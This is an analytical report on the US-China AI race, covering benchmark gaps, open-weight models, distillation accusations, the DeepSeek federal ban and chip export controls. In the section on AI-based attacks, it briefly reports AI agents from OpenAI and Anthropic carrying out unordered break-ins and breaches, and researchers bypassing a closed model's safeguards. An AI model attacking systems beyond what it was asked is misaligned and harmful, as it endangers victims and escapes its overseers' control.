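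By contrast, the gap widened on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In July, Kimi K3 came third, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to RANE (2026). By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch's rate of 14 points a year does not apply to this 18-point gap because the two indexes use different scales. Ahmed suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

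### Why the estimates differ

How far behind a developer appears depends a lot on the task, so a result on one task doesn't describe a model as a whole. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot launched K3, when the model had beaten every American rival at building the visible parts of websites. The Decoder compared that result with one from advanced mathematics. K3 had a rating of 1,679 on Arena's website-building test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 1,631, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, where some American models solved close to 90%.

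Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

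Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, because the questions and many similar ones circulate online. Private tests are harder to prepare for, which makes CAISI's figures more credible, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. However, outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. UK AISI found a shorter lag for V4 Pro, although only on cyber tasks, which is a reason not to treat the eight-month figure as settled.

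Scores also depend on how the tests are set up. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. UK AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Most rankings also leave out price. One full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help a model that succeeds only occasionally. If K3's one success in ten reflects its true chance and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Repetition would help less if the failures share a cause, as they may.

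The strongest Chinese models are not always cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3's average cost at $0.94 a task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for V4 Pro. Comparing the best models at any price can therefore give quite a different gap from comparing models at the same price.

American laboratories may also have models that the public cannot use. RANE pointed out that the rankings that placed K3 near the top left out Anthropic's Mythos model because it was not publicly available. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview when it assessed GLM-5.2. On the ExploitBench hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%, so including the restricted model widened the gap from 20 to 36 percentage points.

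To account for unreleased models, a reader can add the time a laboratory had a model before release to the lag measured from its release date. If a Chinese model matches an American one released six months ago, and the American company had it working three months before release, the lag is nine months. Chinese developers may also hold unreleased models, which would shorten the lag. Unreleased models matter in a race between laboratories, but for misuse by outsiders the lag behind public models matters more.

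A reasonable working estimate is that China's general AI capabilities are about six months behind those of the best public American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure of six and a half months across dozens of tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that a month's lag represents more progress than it used to.

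### Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Canada and Japan

According to Epoch's comparison, American developers built every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025. The current lag of developers outside the United States and China is harder to measure because CAISI and UK AISI have concentrated on Chinese models, but the research on open-weight models suggests a minimum. Even GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model of its time, was six months behind, so the open models of Mistral, Cohere, LG AI Research and the Emirati developers were probably at least that far behind. This minimum is less certain for Mistral because it has also kept some models closed, including Medium 3.

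A follower catches up only if it improves faster than the leaders. Suppose the leaders gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a developer starts 12 points behind, roughly Mistral's position in May 2025. The developer would draw level in two years if it gained 20 points a year and in four years if it gained 17. If it gained 14, it would stay 12 points behind.

Staying a few months behind takes far less computing than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times as high. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could finish a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 17 days. That figure excludes the experiments and failed attempts that precede a successful run, but a well-funded developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi could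 plausibly afford the computing.

France and the United Arab Emirates look best placed to narrow the gap. France's Mistral already trains large general-purpose models, and the Emirati developers have wealthy backers, although they need American permission to get the best chips. Either country might get within a year of the frontier by 2028, but neither seems likely to catch up by then unless the leaders slow down. South Korea, where LG is the clearest candidate, is a little less likely to get within a year. Canada and Japan look least likely to approach the frontier independently, because Canada's Cohere concentrates on business customers and Japan has no developer with a comparable record of building large general-purpose models.

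This ranking is a judgement based on little evidence, and one strong release could overturn it. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, for example. Any of these developers could also catch up sooner by building on a Chinese open-weight model instead of training its own from scratch.

### Talent, electricity and data

Some observers expect China to close the gap because it has more of some resource that AI development needs. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, responded to several such claims in a December 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. She asked whether these advantages would change the outcome if American companies slowed down for a limited time, so her answers apply to the near future, not the next decade.

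The argument about talent relies on China's large number of science graduates and on prominent researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that a few famous returnees do not amount to a general movement. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level, and a shortage of computing power gives their researchers less freedom to experiment.

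The figure of 87 shows that few people have gone back, but it doesn't count those who never left. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. Bloomberg Intelligence also attributed the narrowing gap on LiveBench to deepening Chinese expertise. Qian sees weakness in the fact that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but being only about eight months behind with so few people may equally be evidence of unusually good researchers. Her conclusion that talent will change little during a short slowdown still seems right, because new graduates take years to affect a country's research.

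China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres need a great deal of it. Qian objects that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that China has less electricity per person. The second objection is weak, because supply per person doesn't determine whether a data centre can get a connection. Her main argument is better. She points out that electricity is useful only to someone with chips to run on it, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. As Qian accepts, cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, so China's electricity advantage would matter more if it could make enough of them.

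Qian gives reasons to doubt the claim that state surveillance and closed Chinese platforms give Chinese developers data that nobody else has. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of general text, most of it from the same internet that American developers use. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share what their own platforms hold. In post-training, developers improve the model with specialised examples and practice tasks, for which raw surveillance records are of little use.

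The second stage, post-training, has become much more important. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training would rise from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. She describes China's specialised data industry as young, with laboratories still buying much of what they need. Records of chatbot use do not obviously favour China either. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week, according to 80,000 Hours.

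Qian's account leaves Chinese developers a way around the shortage. If they can buy specialised data, they are limited more by money than by access, and distillation gives them a cheaper source.

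## Tracing how open weights and distillation carry capability across borders

A developer that cannot match the leading American laboratories can still train its own model on their models' answers, a method called distillation. Anyone with suitable computers can also download an open-weight model instead of training one. The two channels often connect, because most of the companies that American officials accuse of distillation also publish weights.

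### What happens after a developer releases weights

Weights are files, and every download creates a complete copy. Moonshot's Kimi K2 line has 1 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At one byte per parameter, that is a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. If Moonshot wanted to withdraw the model, it could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to remove the public one. But it could not find or erase the copies on other people's machines, and their owners could ignore any safer version it released later.

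The developer's safeguards are also weaker after release. The online service's filters may be missing, and although the downloaded model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, anyone who has the weights can weaken that tendency with further training. Moonshot left cyber-related material out of K3.1 Pro's training, and that safeguard may last longer because an attacker would have to teach the model something new, though a determined group with enough data could still do so.

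### How foreign models reach American users

An American who uses DeepSeek's own app sends prompts to servers in China, but can avoid this by running the weights on their own computer or renting access from an American cloud company. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 through its Azure service, and Amazon made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 generally available on its Bedrock service in October 2026, Global Times reported. Cloud companies can watch for abuse and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, but the Accord does not require Microsoft or Amazon to do so.

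American developers also train on text generated by Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. It could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' answers this way. If the accusations of distillation are correct, some capability may have passed from American models to Chinese ones and back.

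Scientific papers give some idea of how widely people use these models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single family of models. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for nearly half. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7%. In 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of papers that used several families. Many of those papers compared models, so including Qwen did not necessarily mean preferring it.

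The 60.5% figure excludes closed models and does not measure downloads, and scientists may value open weights more than businesses do. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cautioned that most people who use Claude probably do not go through OpenRouter. Chinese developers therefore seem to lead in open-weight models, at least among researchers, but the evidence does not show that they lead in AI use overall.

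### The case for open release

Price is the most obvious benefit. In September 2026, according to Global Times, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is the stronger model, so the prices are not directly comparable. Open weights help keep prices down because any cloud company can run the model and undercut competitors that charge too much. Closed models can be cheap too. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was both better and cheaper than Kimi K3, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

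Defenders of open release also worry about who controls access. One told MarketWatch that without open models, closed laboratories would decide who gets the technology. Governments can also restrict access. The US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). A Brazilian company that had built a product on Fable could have lost access overnight, but it would have kept a downloaded copy of Kimi, so the permanence that alarms security officials is valuable to such a customer.

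The strongest safety argument for open weights is that they allow independent study. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and examine how it works internally. A developer could instead share its weights privately with a few institutes, which would allow similar tests with less risk of misuse, but the developer would then choose who tests its model.

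These benefits have to be weighed separately for each model. Researchers and small companies gain a lot from a model that writes adequate software. If the next version can also break into a hospital's network, they gain a little more, but the possible harm increases much more.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants its model to write better programs can send a stronger model thousands of programming tasks, discard the answers that fail, and train its own model, the student, on the rest. The training adjusts the student's parameters to make each successive token of a saved answer more probable. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the student's attempts or write new practice tasks.

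In its original, narrower sense, distillation meant training a student model to reproduce the probabilities a stronger model gave to possible next words, such as 70% for one word and 20% for another. Companies that sell access to their models do not usually reveal these probabilities, so a competitor sees only the words the model chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for current practice.

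A model can learn much more from worked solutions than from final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. After training on questions and final answers, the model scored 3.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on the reasoning of Gemini, Claude and GPT models, it scored between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, training on the reasoning raised its score only from 11.3% to between 12.1% and 16.3%. The large Chinese models start far ahead of Llama-3.2-3B, so neither result shows how much Claude's answers would improve them.

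Narrow skills also seem to transfer more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen models trained on its answers. On MATH, R1 scored 97.3% and a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same small model scored 33.8%, while a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%.

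### The accusations and the replies

The three companies Anthropic accused had very unequal shares of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was seeking, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects that would satisfy censors |
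| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign in progress, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is specific and plausible, but Anthropic holds the underlying records and competes with the companies it accused.

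Anthropic later made similar claims about Alibaba and Z.ai. It attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other laboratory and said that Z.ai had distilled the cyber skills of several frontier models while developing GLM-5.3, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the legal and policy journal Just Security. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September.

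In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’ amid Moonshot AI copying Anthropic*). In a joint advisory published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

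Some details in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so the claim makes sense only if the agencies mean later versions and the dates they give are approximate. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These details do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists for individual models.

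Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. Its Commerce Ministry called the advisory's claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot had issued no statement on the claim about Fable by 24 July (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Independent researchers said that evidence for that claim was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

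The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its reply does not address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* provides evidence about distillation that does not depend on any company's private records. It describes asking AI models which model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 could recognise text by earlier Kimi models but attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. This suggests that the newer models' style had moved towards Claude's, as it might after distillation. However, Fable 5.2 also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, from the American company xAI, to GPT. Models can also pick up a style from AI-written text on the internet, and a similar style is weak evidence of how much skill a model has gained.

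### How much distillation contributes

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, used Anthropic's figures to estimate how much data was collected from Claude. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of comparable training examples. Lambert concluded that the Claude data could meaningfully improve the two companies' models but was not a crucial factor, and that DeepSeek's share was negligible.

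He gave two reasons for caution. Training a model on another model's answers sometimes makes it worse, so using them well takes research. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The model has to make those attempts itself rather than copy another model's answers, and this takes a lot of compute.

Epoch AI put somewhat more weight on distillation, suggesting that it might reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. For example, if a laboratory had a tenth of its competitor's compute and distillation cut its needs by two-thirds, it could do what would otherwise take three-tenths of the competitor's compute, which would still leave it well behind. Epoch AI called its evidence patchy and doubted that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

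Other commentators expect Chinese developers to manage without distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it helps them but is far from the main driver of their progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would set some laboratories back temporarily and would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies that have their own data.

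Lambert and Epoch AI made their estimates before the accusations about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so those estimates may understate distillation's current contribution. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers considerable time on coding and on tasks that require a model to use tools. But the agencies' description of it as the core of those developers' strategy goes further than the public evidence supports. Measuring how much a company gained would require comparing its model with one trained without the tokens it collected, because the number of tokens indicates only how hard the company tried.

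### Account checks and proposed laws

Anthropic has tightened identity checks for the types of account that distillers abused most often, and it shares technical warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies. The September advisory also recommended giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Providers could secretly route these users to weaker models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

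Such measures can make distillation harder, but they also affect honest customers. If a provider had 10 million honest accounts and wrongly suspected one in a thousand, 10,000 customers would receive worse answers without knowing why. Distillation has also continued despite the checks. Anthropic announced stricter verification in February and later reported a campaign by Z.ai in June and July. That campaign lasted 17 days, perhaps because Anthropic had become quicker at stopping such campaigns, or perhaps because Z.ai had collected what it wanted.

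A company could protect its best model from distillation more reliably by offering it only to selected customers or inside its own products. It would lose revenue, and Lambert does not expect any leading laboratory to stop selling general access soon. He thinks distillation is almost impossible to block completely and that limits on chip sales would achieve more.

US officials and legislators have considered punishing the distillers and restricting Americans who use their models. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of imposing sanctions and requiring companies that deploy Chinese models to disclose that to their customers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. Sanctions could drive investors and foreign business away from Moonshot or Alibaba, which might deter the next campaign, but they would not remove any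 capability the companies had already gained. A disclosure rule would help customers who care about a model's origin, but it would do nothing about misuse.

In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with abuses such as using false identities, and that this confusion was driving bills and an executive order aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models. A law against fraudulent access would address Anthropic's complaint, whereas a law against building on Chinese weights would mostly burden American companies, since their competitors in Europe and Asia could keep using the same models.

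### The federal ban on DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Secretary Markwayne Mullin had signed it on 24 July, and it took effect that month, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they already have, unless they obtain an exception. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It excludes national security systems, which come under separate authorities.

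The department's main concern was that employees' prompts could reach China. That risk is real with DeepSeek's own app and website, but much smaller when an American company runs the weights on its own servers, because the prompts need not leave the country. The department's other concerns, including hidden malware and biased or inaccurate answers, could also apply to downloaded weights, and they are a better reason for covering tools built by other companies.

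The order probably changed little in practice. The Commerce Department and the Navy had already banned DeepSeek on government devices, as had several states, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported that, as of June 2025, the Department of Agriculture knew of only one attempt by anyone there to reach DeepSeek since January, which it had blocked.

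The order does not cover private computers, as TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* pointed out, so companies and individuals may still download and run DeepSeek's models. The order also names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could comply by switching to a tool built on Kimi or GLM, which might raise many of the same concerns. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would have gone further by creating a register of AI systems from foreign adversaries. The order is a sensible protection for government data, but it does not limit what criminals can do with the weights.

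### Whether AI-based attacks come from Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. A Reuters report of the same interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), reports the weaker claim that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. Attackers are using such models, but not every AI-based attack seen today originates in them.

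The case reported by Forbes and relayed by NDTV Profit is enough to refute that claim, because the hacker used an older version of Claude alongside DeepSeek and Kimi models. The public account gives no breakdown of how much each model contributed, so readers cannot tell from it whether the attacks would have failed without the Chinese models or without Claude.

American models have also carried out attacks that nobody ordered, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed. These accidents are weak evidence of which models criminals prefer, but they show that an attack can originate in an American laboratory. People can also deliberately bypass a closed model's safeguards. Fortune reported that Amazon researchers got around Fable's protections and reached the cyber capabilities of the underlying Mythos model.

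Known cases are not enough to determine what share of attacks involves Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how customers use their services and sometimes publish what they find. But a developer cannot see what an attacker does with downloaded weights on a private server, so investigators may never learn which model was involved. Public records therefore probably understate attacks with open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Bessent could be right that these models are a growing part of the problem, but he would need evidence from victims' systems to show it.

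A model's country of origin may matter less than whether its weights are open. Anthropic can close a criminal's account, but neither Moonshot nor OpenAI can switch off a downloaded copy of a model it has released. Bessent's preferred defence is to keep American laboratories ahead so that they can supply protective tools. These could help against attackers using models from any country, provided hospitals, small companies and other likely victims get them before attackers get comparable models.

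## Judging what export controls on chips can restrain

The United States and a few friendly governments control most of the steps in making the best AI chips. Chips are physical goods, unlike weights and model outputs, so restricting their export is the US government's main way to affect developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have signed no American pledge. Export controls limit how much compute those developers can get, but they apply to Chinese laboratories regardless of how careful each one is.

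### Who makes AI chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that frontier developers use. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

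American law applies to some of the foreign companies in this chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over goods made entirely abroad if they depend on American designs, software or equipment. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, in December 2024 the government extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all such machines do. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory at the same time, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

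Washington still needs other governments' cooperation to limit China's chipmaking. It acted alone in October 2022 when it introduced its first broad controls on China's chip industry, and Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* warned that their long-term effectiveness would depend on the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan and the Netherlands then restricted equipment sales. A year later the United States widened its own equipment controls, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling to China without help, but it can keep China from building a competitor to TSMC only if the Dutch and Japanese governments also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

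### National shares of AI compute

No government publishes a count of its country's AI chips, so researchers estimate. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio of US to Chinese chips at roughly 16 to 1. Assuming the rest of the world has 15% of the total, the United States would have about 80% and China about 5%.

An older survey by Epoch AI found a smaller gap. It used public reports on about 500 AI supercomputers, calculated each machine's peak speed from its chips, and added up the results by country. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the survey and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to publicise machines that contain restricted chips. American companies have also built many data centres since then, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence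 supports a large American lead but not a precise ratio.

Counting by location also misses chips that developers rent abroad. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, a survey of this kind counts the compute as Malaysia's.

### The controls in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. The table shows the main ones on AI chips as of early December 2026.

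| Destination or user | Is a licence required? | How BIS decides | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets conditions | None |
| China, for better chips | Yes | Presumes refusal | None |
| Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Yes | Presumes refusal | None |
| Foreign data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Yes | Case by case | Systems that only recommend products or content |
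| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Yes | Case by case | Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent |

The United Arab Emirates is subject to a separate US licence requirement, with an exception for certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American permission therefore also affects how quickly the Technology Innovation Institute, G42 and other Emirati developers can expand.

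### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify for this review.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is under the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, but a Blackwell B200 is over it, with a TPP of about 36,000. The H200 is also under a second limit, on how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory, and the B200 is over that one too.

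The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

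The laboratory tests only the chips' performance. None of these conditions requires the buyer to test the models it trains on the chips or to secure the models' weights, although BIS could conceivably add such a condition to a case-by-case licence.

### The overseas rental gap

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent time on them in another country. In October 2023, BIS barred exports to third countries that were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explained, the text did not specify whether this covered chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese customer used them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

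Chinese companies had also bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS guidance published on 31 May 2026 stated that those purchases needed a licence too. One unnamed source guessed that the companies had obtained hundreds of thousands of chips this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance let data centres keep using the affected chips they already had.

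The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips those companies can use at one data centre or at several linked ones.

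The threshold equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, which would take about 17 days on 10,000 chips, would take about 224 days on 750 chips working at the same speed. A Chinese developer could still use a data centre just below the threshold for experiments, but would struggle to train a near-frontier model there in time to compete.

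The rule also covers some indirect use. If a Singaporean company trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models, the Chinese company's use can count towards the threshold, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must check who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt.

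### The exemption for American companies

The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States lets an exporter send chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, provided the exporter files monthly reports. But it does not let the company rent out more than 12 million TPP from that data centre to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirmed that the worldwide data-centre control has no exception for American operators.

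Before BIS published the rule, The Information reported that the rule would exempt American-operated data centres that blocked users in countries such as China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Under the final rule, any data centre that blocks those users stays outside the worldwide control, whoever operates it. American companies have their advantage in the five named countries, where Microsoft or Amazon can keep expanding while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence.

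### Weaknesses in the data-centre rule

A Chinese company could rent 300 H200s from each of ten data centres. If the sites did not share workloads and had no other restricted customers, each would be below the threshold, but the company would have 3,000 chips in total. Training one large model across the sites would probably make them count as linked, but the company could use each site to answer requests from a different group of customers. That would free chips at home for training. BIS would have to know how the sites divided the work as well as how many chips each had.

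The rule also applies to chips exported or transferred abroad. It does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote access more generally, but it has not become law.

Without the law, the rule might also be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported the bill as if it needed new powers. WilmerHale therefore questioned whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now argues that one part is not new, because its 2023 wording always covered data centres where a Chinese company had more than half the compute.

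Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. American officials can cut off future chip supplies to a foreign operator that ignores the deadline, but they cannot switch off the chips it already has. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing under the rule. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

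### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because smugglers hide their shipments. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 14 clusters of 10,000 chips each. Even if the true figure was much lower, several developers could have trained strong models on smuggled chips.

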